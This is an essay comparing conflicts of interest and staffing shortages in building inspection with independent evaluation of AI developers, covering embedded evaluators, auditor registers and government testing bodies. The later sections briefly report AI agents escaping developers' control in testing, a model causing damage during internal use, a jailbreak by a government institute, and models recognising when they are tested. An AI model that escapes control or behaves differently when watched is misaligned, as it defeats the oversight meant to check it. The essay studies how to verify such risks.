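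Most buyers have never heard of the inspection firm, so they won't pay more for a flat because a strict firm passed it. Builders therefore have little reason to hire a strict firm, and a reputation for strictness does little to protect a firm's business.

### Turkey's inspection firms

Turkey created this kind of market after the 1999 earthquake near Istanbul. Under a 2001 law, private firms of engineers and architects inspected new private buildings, at first only in pilot provinces that included Hatay and Gaziantep. The government extended the system nationwide in 2011.

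In Turkey, the landowner was officially the inspection firm's client. But Turkish landowners often give a contractor their land in exchange for some of the finished flats, and the contractor then runs the project. Until 2019, contractors could appoint and pay the inspection firm. The New Arab reported that owners and contractors had long seen inspection as a formality. Mehmet Akdogan, who runs an engineering company in Ankara, told the construction magazine ENR that the landowner sees a chance to make extra money, so he "tries to find ways out, to negotiate".

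Even a strict inspector had little power over a builder. Emir Şahin, a technician at an inspection firm in Gaziantep, was checking a site in the district of Nizip when he noticed that a newly finished building nearby had an extra balcony that wasn't in its plans. He asked the contractor whose site he was inspecting how anyone had got away with it, and the contractor said he was going to do the same once Şahin finished his inspection. Only the municipality could fine the contractor or tear the balcony down, and Şahin told The New Arab that municipalities sometimes ignored violations. He also said inspectors often received threats, including death threats.

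Of the nearly 30,000 inspected buildings in Hatay, 98 collapsed in 2023. More would probably have collapsed if the inspections had been worthless, although the better code may be the main reason so few did. Local engineers said that about 50 of the 98 stood on loose soil near a river in Odabaşı, a neighbourhood of Antakya. A lawyer there said the permitted height had risen within a few years from three or four floors to between eight and ten. An inspection firm could have honestly checked such a block against its approved drawings and found nothing wrong. The Turkish record therefore shows a clear conflict of interest, but we can't tell from it how many collapses that conflict caused.

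Since 2019, the ministry responsible for construction has assigned an inspection firm to each new building through an electronic system, instead of letting contractors choose. The owner still pays for the inspection but can't reward a lenient firm with more work. The 2023 earthquakes were a poor test of this change because most buildings standing at the time had received their permits before it took effect.

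### Forged calculations in Japan

A Japanese scandal from 2005 suggests that handing all inspection back to public officials would not be enough, even though they have no clients to lose.

Until 1999, only local governments could approve building plans in Japan. Japan then let private companies approve them too, and owners could choose and pay the company. In November 2005, the land ministry announced that the architect Hidetsugu Aneha had forged the structural calculations for apartment blocks and hotels. Investigators eventually found about 100 such buildings. Some had less than half the earthquake resistance the code required, and their residents had to move out.

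Aneha ran the calculation software twice, once with the correct earthquake forces, which the building failed to withstand, and once with much smaller forces, which it withstood. He then joined the opening pages of the first printout, which listed the correct forces, to the closing pages of the second, which showed that the building passed. A checker who compared the pages carefully or redid the calculation could have caught him. But the ministry had approved the software, and many checkers trusted any printout that ended without an error.

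A private company called eHomes had passed many of the plans, but other private companies and several local governments had also missed forgeries. The conflict of interest therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a checker who doesn't redo the work will miss a forgery no matter who pays the fee.

Commercial pressure may have mattered more to the forger, Aneha. His designs attracted clients because they used less steel and were cheaper to build. He told parliament that a construction company had pressed him to use less steel and threatened to take its work elsewhere, but the Tokyo District Court found that he had begun forging calculations before the alleged pressure. It convicted him of lying to parliament and breaking building laws, and sentenced him to five years in prison.

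From June 2007, larger buildings needed a second review of their structural calculations by separate experts. The government also lengthened the time allowed for checking plans, increased penalties and required inspections during construction for apartment blocks of three or more storeys. The authorities were badly prepared for the extra work, and in September 2007 builders started over 40 percent fewer homes than a year earlier. The developer of several of Aneha's blocks had gone bankrupt and could not compensate the buyers, so a law in force since 2009 requires sellers of new homes to hold insurance or deposit money against defects.

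At first, the office checking the plans requested the second review. Since 2015, owners have applied for it directly and can choose among the approved reviewers where there is more than one. This saves time but brings back part of the conflict of interest that the private checkers had.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when inspectors no longer depend on the people they inspect comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

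Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an audit every year. A private auditor certified by the regulator measured pollution at the factory and sent the regulator a report. The factory chose and paid the auditor, often too little to cover the cost of proper measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed four things:

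- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements.
- Other engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, and the auditors knew this would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a chimney's smoke. The repeated measurements put the figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

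Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system were false passes, in which the auditor reported a legal level when the true level was illegal. The new system reduced false passes by about 80 percent, which would leave about 6 percent of readings.

Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported much more honestly at the plants the researchers assigned them, while continuing to pass dirty plants that had hired them directly. This rules out the explanation that Gujarat simply had dishonest or incompetent auditors, because the same people, with the same training and equipment, told the truth when they had no reason to lie.

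The plants' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

Because the auditors got all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The higher fee may explain part of the effect, since an auditor who can't afford to take a measurement may make one up. Pollution is also easier to recheck than construction, because an engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later but can't easily look inside a column after the concrete has set.

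In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the whole audit scheme. Turkey's 2019 reform similarly took the choice of inspector away from the builder. The experiment suggests that Turkey should also repeat a random sample of inspections before the concrete is poured.

### State approval of school inspectors in California

California has used a different arrangement for its public schools since 1933. In March of that year, an earthquake in Long Beach destroyed 70 schools a few hours after pupils had gone home. The legislature passed the Field Act a month later.

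Under the Act, engineers from the state architect's office check the drawings of every new public school. The school district then hires an inspector to follow the construction. The inspector must have passed a state exam, and the state must approve the inspector for that project. The architect, the engineer, the inspector and the contractor must each file reports stating, under penalty of perjury, that the work matches the approved drawings.

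Under the Act, the district pays the inspector, and there is no central pool like Gujarat's. But the contractor has no say in who inspects the work, and the district will own the school for decades. The state's approval still matters because a district that wants its school finished on time and within budget may prefer a lenient inspector.

No school built under the Act has collapsed in an earthquake. That is better evidence than the absence of pupil deaths, since several of California's worst earthquakes happened when schools were empty. Still, schools are mostly low buildings, and the state also reviews their design more thoroughly, so inspection alone doesn't explain the record.

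The state has not always enforced the Act well. In 2011, the news organisation California Watch found that at least 20,000 school building projects lacked the final safety certificate required by law. Children were using these uncertified buildings, some of which were missing only paperwork while others had unresolved safety problems.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An AI developer that assesses its own model is like a builder inspecting columns it built, with no outside inspector. The same managers choose and pay the testers, decide what to publish, and can reassign anyone whose results are inconvenient.

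In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise.

#### METR at Anthropic

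Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in detail. METR's team has about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to some information, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could accidentally leak it, but it can make exceptions when the architecture matters to a risk. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

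According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. METR can say publicly what access it had and whether it considers a redaction justified.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Karnofsky had described the pressure inside Anthropic to find that a model was below a threshold, and an evaluator anxious to keep its access could easily have accepted the company's view.

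In its October review of another part of the same Risk Report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. It did the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage, though Anthropic did neither.

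Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily a few weeks later. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, which went beyond the categories it announced in October.

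Anthropic's reason is believable, since details about faster research are valuable to competitors. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text. Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because evaluators see more information that a company has good reason to keep secret.

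METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But it could lose that access, and an organisation that studies the most advanced models can do much less without it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away whenever it liked. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, with whom they share an office building. Financial auditors must follow much stricter rules about such ties.

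Both objections are fair, though Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR's criticism since then is evidence against the idea that METR is too friendly to speak up. But it doesn't show what would happen if METR reported something that could stop a major Anthropic release. Anthropic could then decline to renew the arrangement.

Anthropic's second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to call independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to test its models and safeguards, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under Anthropic's own definition of independence, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. The fee may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but it could matter a great deal to the division that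 does the testing.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. In the long run, it would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

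OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the programme it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was unusually open about its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, stating that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models and some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

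One of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about such models. This is a serious gap, because a company may keep its most capable models internal for months before releasing them, if it releases them at all. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is better placed than the public to act on them, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed.

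Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

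Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make training safer. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it is closer to hiring a consulting engineer than a building inspector. The work may make the models safer, but outsiders won't learn from it whether OpenAI follows its framework.

#### California's register of auditors

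In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The register is due by 2029.

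A register can keep out auditors who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest. But the auditors in Gujarat were also officially certified, and they still passed dirty plants when the plants chose and paid them. The register's effectiveness therefore depends largely on whether California lets a developer choose any auditor on it.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring major developers to get an independent audit every year. Compulsory audits could make the conflict worse if developers choose the auditor. A company that volunteers for evaluation wants people to believe the result, so it has some reason to pick a respected organisation, but one that needs an audit only to satisfy the law may look for the most lenient auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

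### How the AI arrangements compare with Gujarat's

The table compares the four arrangements. The entries for California are partly guesses, because the state has yet to put its laws into practice.

| | Self-assessment | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | California's registered auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Probably the developer, from a state list |
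| Who pays | Developer | METR took no fee; Anthropic provided free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Probably the developer |
| What access | Everything | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | What OpenAI agrees to for each project | Not yet clear |
| Who can block publication | Developer | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact | OpenAI can redact, and bars Transluce from publishing on internal models | Not yet clear |
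| Who can dismiss | Developer | Anthropic, by not renewing | OpenAI, by not renewing | Probably the developer; the state may be able to remove an auditor from the list |

None of these arrangements assigns evaluators at random. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their evaluators, and can choose others next time. Both picked organisations with good reputations, but nothing would stop a less careful company from picking a lenient evaluator.

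The funding is closer to Gujarat's model. METR and Transluce accept no fees from the companies for this work, which removes the most direct form of dependence. But most nonprofits rely on donations, which could not pay for an audit of every developer every year. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund they don't control, would match the central pool more closely.

AI safety assessments are only partly rechecked. When METR reviews Anthropic's Risk Report, it checks the company's assessment of itself, much as the engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors. But METR does this by agreement with the company and only on selected topics. Nobody has a second evaluator repeat a random sample of tests, so neither companies nor outside evaluators have to worry that such a check will expose a careless result.

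Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant. METR reports to the public, and Transluce's full findings go to a committee of OpenAI's parent foundation. California's attorney general could use a published finding in a lawsuit, but no official routinely receives the evidence. Who receives the findings may matter as much as who chooses the evaluator, because the factories cut pollution only when an honest report could hurt them.

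Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be hard. Gujarat's auditors measured quantities with legal limits, and a second engineer could measure them again. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make clear, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify in this way. No accepted test shows whether a model would try to escape human control, so two careful, honest evaluators could reach different conclusions.

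Cotra's objection applies less to the simpler promises in a framework. A second evaluator can rerun the test behind xAI's old limit on dishonesty and compare the scores, if the company supplies the same version of the model. Someone with access to company records can check whether the company ran a required test before a release, or whether staff used a model before its safeguards were ready. For these promises, a state could copy Gujarat's system almost directly by assigning auditors from a register, paying them from a common fund and having other auditors repeat a sample of their work.

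## Too few inspectors, with too little access

Random assignment and a common fund could make auditors more honest, but there also have to be enough auditors to do the work. A city with honest, competent building inspectors can still fail to enforce its seismic code if it has too few of them.

Suppose 500 buildings go up in a city each year, and each needs eight one-hour visits, for a total of 4,000 hours. An inspector who works 200 eight-hour days has 1,600 hours a year, so one inspector can cover 40 percent of the visits. If travel and paperwork add 45 minutes to each visit, the total rises to 7,000 hours, and the inspector can cover about 23 percent.

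The inspector then has to skip sites, skip visits or hurry. A ten-minute visit leaves the same signature in the file as a one-hour visit, so the city's records may not show a problem.

Inspectors also have to arrive at the right time. The steel ties in a column may be in place for only a few hours before the crew pours the concrete. If ten crews are ready on the same dry morning, the city's inspectors can't reach them all, even if there are enough inspectors for the year's work. Every hour of waiting costs the contractor money, so the inspector is under pressure to let the crew go ahead.

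Some of the work needs scarce skills. A trained technician can measure the spacing of ties, but rechecking the calculations for a 15-storey tower requires a structural engineer, who could often earn more by designing towers.

A shortage of inspectors also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose a builder saves $100,000 by using weak columns, and an inspector who visits while the fault is visible has an 80 percent chance of noticing it. If the inspector always makes that visit, a penalty of just over $125,000 is enough to deter the builder. If the inspector makes it only 40 percent of the time, the chance of discovery falls to 32 percent, and the penalty has to exceed $312,500.

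### Understaffed building departments

Rich countries have this problem too. Burby and May's *Issues for Regulatory Enforcement and Compliance with Building Codes* reports a 1995 survey of 819 US local governments and the 33 states that had comprehensive building regulations. The median rating local agencies gave to compliance in their area was 8 on a ten-point scale, and a quarter of them rated it 6 or lower. The agencies were grading their own work, so true compliance may have been lower.

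Two-thirds of the agencies gave high priority to the structural parts of the code, but only 17 percent gave high priority to the seismic provisions. This is partly sensible, since much of the country rarely has earthquakes, and the figure was 57 percent in high-hazard areas. The result is more worrying in moderate-hazard areas, such as New England, South Carolina and the area around the New Madrid fault zone in the central United States, where only 22 percent of agencies gave the seismic provisions high priority even though earthquakes can cause substantial damage.

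Burby and May then estimated how much compliance would improve if an agency moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile on various measures. Improving all of them would raise compliance by 36 percent. Staffing had the largest effect, at 17 percent. More effort on tasks such as checking plans and visiting sites would add 9 percent, and better technical expertise 5 percent.

These are correlations, and well-staffed towns may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. The statistical model explained less than a third of the variation in compliance. But the estimate for staffing is plausible, because an agency can't find faults on sites it doesn't visit.

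Hiring more inspectors seems to help agencies catch more violations, but staffing made no measurable difference to contractors' willingness to follow the code voluntarily. Contractors were more willing where agencies had active leadership and good legal support, and usually helped builders comply instead of only punishing them.

The Insurance Services Office, a company that supplies data to insurers, grades how well American communities enforce their building codes, with 1 as the best grade. In *Quality Assurance by the Public Sector*, Sutter found that fewer than 7 percent of communities had one of the top three grades, and only five had a 1. Enforcement was weaker on average in states vulnerable to earthquakes.

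That can be consistent with the 1995 survey, in which agencies in dangerous areas paid more attention to earthquakes, because the survey asked about the priority of one part of the code, whereas the ratings cover enforcement as a whole. A department can give earthquakes high priority and still have too few people. Sutter also found that enforcement was generally better in places with larger state and local governments, which fits the survey's result on staffing.

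Shortages are often worse in poorer countries. The World Bank's 2015 report *Building Regulation for Resilience* described building departments in many of these countries as short of money and qualified staff. It recommended that they put more effort into advising builders and less into policing them.

#### Training builders in Nepal

Evidence from Nepal suggests that advice and training can reduce the work left for inspectors. Nepal revised its seismic code after the 2015 Gorkha earthquake, which killed about 9,000 people. *Implementation Barriers and Socio-Economic Implications of Nepal's Revised Seismic Building Codes* (Sigdel, 2026) surveyed 245 engineers, local builders and building owners in five municipalities. Only 78 (32 percent) had what the study counted as adequate knowledge of the new rules. The share was 57 percent among engineers and 18 percent among builders, who place the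 steel.

Certified engineers also assessed 30 construction sites:

| Formal training | Sites | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40 hours | 8 | 90% |
| 20 to 39 hours | 12 | 70% |
| Less than 20 hours | 10 | 50% |

The exact percentages are unreliable because there were so few sites. Sigdel also didn't assign the training at random, and careful firms may be more likely both to train their workers and to follow the code. Money affects compliance too, since the new rules raised construction costs by about 11 percent.

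If training did cause even part of the difference, it could greatly help an overstretched inspector. An inspector who can fully inspect 40 percent of a city's 500 sites, chosen at random, would miss about 150 of the 250 sites that break the code at 50 percent compliance. At 90 percent compliance, the inspector would miss about 30 of 50.

Training is less likely to help AI developers, because they employ many of the people who know most about testing AI models. Governments are more likely to lack that knowledge.

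### Governments' capacity to check AI developers

The bodies that might check AI developers have very different powers and resources.

| Body | What it can do | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models if developers agree | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models if developers agree | Up to $10 million in 2024, for its predecessor |
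| EU AI Office | Demand documents and access to models; the Commission can fine developers | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks | 1,914 positions proposed for 2026–27, for the whole agency |
| California Department of Justice | Investigate and sue | Eight positions, under an early estimate for SB 53 |

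#### Britain and the United States

The AI Security Institute, a research directorate of Britain's science department, showed with its ten-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex that a government can hire skilled testers. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracted good technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

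It also has money, including an extra £120 million announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify how many years the sum has to last. That is roughly $160 million, or about three days' revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. It is still a large sum for testing, since paying a few hundred experts would cost much less than training a leading model.

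But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain got its access back after 17 days. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, so a tester who lost 17 of those days would have had ten left.

The British government has not yet tried to change this. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A company can still decline, much as if a building inspector needed the builder's permission to enter the site.

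The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, but couldn't make OpenAI accept its interpretation of the results.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the five. It can demand documents from developers and get access to models to evaluate them, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can impose fines. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research funding, robotics and the spread of AI through European industry, and only one of its units specialised in safety. Its request for more documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about their escaped agents suggests that staff read the first batch carefully, but testing a company's answers against its internal records would take more work.

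#### California

California's SB 53 divides the work between two agencies. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes and includes the state's Seismic Safety Commission. The office's total budget is a poor guide to its capacity to deal with AI, because $2.4 billion of the $3 billion proposed for 2026–27 was for special programmes and grants (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026).

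California's attorney general, who heads the state Department of Justice, enforces SB 53. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the Legislature reported that the department expected to need eight positions, including lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The expected cost, with outside consultants, was about $2 million a year. Under that version, the staff would also have reviewed incident reports, which the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services.

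SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so researchers and journalists can't make up for a shortage of staff by reading the reports. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries, but only from 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

### What it would take to verify a framework

SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check routinely whether a developer has followed its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This prediction has largely been correct in the first year. The Midas Project raised the main disputes over OpenAI's frameworks, and California sued only after the attack on Hugging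 Face became public.

A more favourable account comes from *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53 by a group led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In the group's view, the law lets companies design their own safety practices but enables government bodies to verify their claims, and it produces evidence that can guide later laws.

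Both descriptions are partly right. The state has real power to sue over a false claim and demand evidence in court. But that is like sending an engineer to a building after a complaint, and a city that did only this would never inspect the columns in most of its buildings. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs more capacity for evaluation and must ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

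More reporting would help only if someone had time to read the reports. Suppose a stricter law had required OpenAI to report each of the 80 or more times it lost control of its agents in testing, and each incident took an investigator 40 hours. That would be at least 3,200 hours of work, or about a year for two full-time investigators. If five developers each had as many incidents, the state would need ten investigators, but the early estimate was for only eight positions, including secretaries.

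California is considering such a law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to propose ways to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published in November, sets out the resulting proposals: baseline standards set by the state, wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If enacted, each would add work for officials or for the private auditors on the state's planned register.

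#### How much an auditor needs to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what a thorough check of a developer would involve. Auditors would study the insides of models, how the company trains them and how it divides its computing power. They would also read records of safety decisions and interview staff. The paper proposes four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system.
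- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

According to the paper, levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because they need technical methods and organisations that don't exist. Even a government with unlimited money couldn't buy the most thorough inspections today, but it could pay for research and pilot projects and get much closer to level 2.

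Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors, and its admission that the top levels are out of reach doesn't help sell audits.

### Developers and overseers recruit the same people

Hiring is hard because few people understand both frontier models and how to test them, and AI developers want the same people. For example, according to the contributor notes in the Carnegie report, Michael Chen, one of its thirteen writers, now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, while Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Another of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert report for California that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach, and now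 works at Anthropic, which the law covers.

A handful of job moves can't show how many people leave government for industry, and nothing about these moves is improper. Such moves can even help, because a developer may follow a rule better if it employs someone who knows what the rule is for, and an official who has worked on AI is harder to mislead.

Officials who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing. But a waiting period makes it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts. A government that adopts one may have to pay higher salaries, since its experts would have to give up their best-paid alternatives for a year or more after they leave.

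### What makes AI easier to inspect

An AI regulator has far fewer sites to visit than a city does, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A government could afford a permanent team for each company, whereas no city can put an inspector on every building site.

One AI model can also serve millions of people, which spreads the cost of inspecting it. At $15,000, inspecting a block of 30 flats costs $500 per household, while a $10 million inspection of a model with 100 million users costs ten cents per user. Cost is therefore a poor reason to leave a leading model uninspected.

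Copies of a model are identical, unlike the columns in a building. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, and the developer can correct every copy at once if it runs the model on its own computers. A developer can also save a copy of the model at each stage of training and keep records of what the model did. An auditor who arrives late can examine these, unlike a building inspector who arrives after the concrete is poured.

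The drawback is that a flaw testers miss in a popular model also reaches every user, whereas a weak building that a city misses endangers only the people in it. A regulator that checked four of the five leading models could still miss the one that causes a disaster.

### What makes AI harder to inspect

A finding about an AI model goes out of date faster than a finding about a building. An inspector's finding that a column has the right ties stays true for decades unless someone alters the column. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

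METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. An evaluator who began a study of that length when OpenAI released the full GPT-5.6 in July would not have finished before Astra came out. Brundage and colleagues propose dividing the work by how fast things change. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture at intervals, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. That would save some labour, but the monitoring needs a permanent connection to the company's systems, which no voluntary agreement guarantees.

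The tests are also immature. A building inspector can measure the gap between two ties with a tape and compare it with a number in the code. OpenAI had no such measure for the long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, and hiring more evaluators wouldn't have produced one. Models often recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

The hardest problem may be getting access early enough. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage during that period. An outside evaluator who first sees a model shortly before its release is like a building inspector who arrives after the concrete has set. This is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use. California receives summaries of internal risk from the developers themselves, normally every three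 months, but GPT-5.6 and Astra came out less than three months apart.

Testing at every stage, as California's proposals recommend, would take many more experts than a single check before release would. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, which covers only one kind of risk, will take six people four months, or two person-years. Giving the same attention to four kinds of risk at five developers would take 40 person-years. A government could afford to employ 40 people for a year, but it would have to find them, and then repeat the work for the next generation of models.

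## Bribes, amnesties and rewritten rules

Hiring enough inspectors helps only if the rule they check stays in force and applies to everyone. Suppose an inspector finds that the steel ties in several columns are too far apart, and fixing them would cost the builder $20,000. The builder could bribe the inspector to ignore the fault, wait for the state to grant an amnesty, or persuade the committee that writes the code to allow wider spacing.

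The columns are equally weak whether a builder bribes an inspector, the government grants an amnesty, or the rule is rewritten. But bribery is a crime, an amnesty is a public act of government, and a rule change may even be an improvement if engineers have learned that the old spacing requirement was stricter than necessary. AI developers can change their rules more easily than builders can because they write their own frameworks.

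### Corruption and earthquake deaths

Suppose an inspector who takes a bribe has a 5 percent chance of getting caught and losing a job worth $50,000, an expected loss of $2,500. If violating the code is worth $20,000 to the builder, any bribe between $2,500 and $20,000 benefits them both, while the residents bear the earthquake risk.

In *Corruption kills*, Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) made the best-known attempt to measure corruption's effect on earthquake deaths. They compiled a new catalogue of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010, separating these from deaths in tsunamis, landslides and fires. They compared the deaths with national income per person and with an index from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International that combines surveys of how corrupt people believe each country to be.

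Poor countries tend to have both more corruption and weaker buildings, so Ambraseys and Bilham compared each country's corruption with the level typical for its income. About 83 percent of the earthquake deaths they studied occurred in countries that were more corrupt than their incomes would suggest. Chile and New Zealand, which were less corrupt than their incomes would suggest, had few deaths. Japan had many despite its wealth and low corruption, which they attributed to buildings in Kobe that were older than the seismic code.

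The 83 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it's hard to interpret without knowing what share of the people exposed to earthquakes lived in the unusually corrupt countries. If 80 percent of them did, 83 percent would be unremarkable. A few disasters also account for much of the total. Estimates of the deaths in Haiti in 2010 range from under 85,000 to 300,000, so the choice of estimate can noticeably change the result. The relevant level of corruption is the level when a building went up, but the index only began in 1995, so Ambraseys and Bilham had to assume that earlier levels were similar. They acknowledged that their correlation can't fully separate corruption from poverty and that their figures have "no predictive value".

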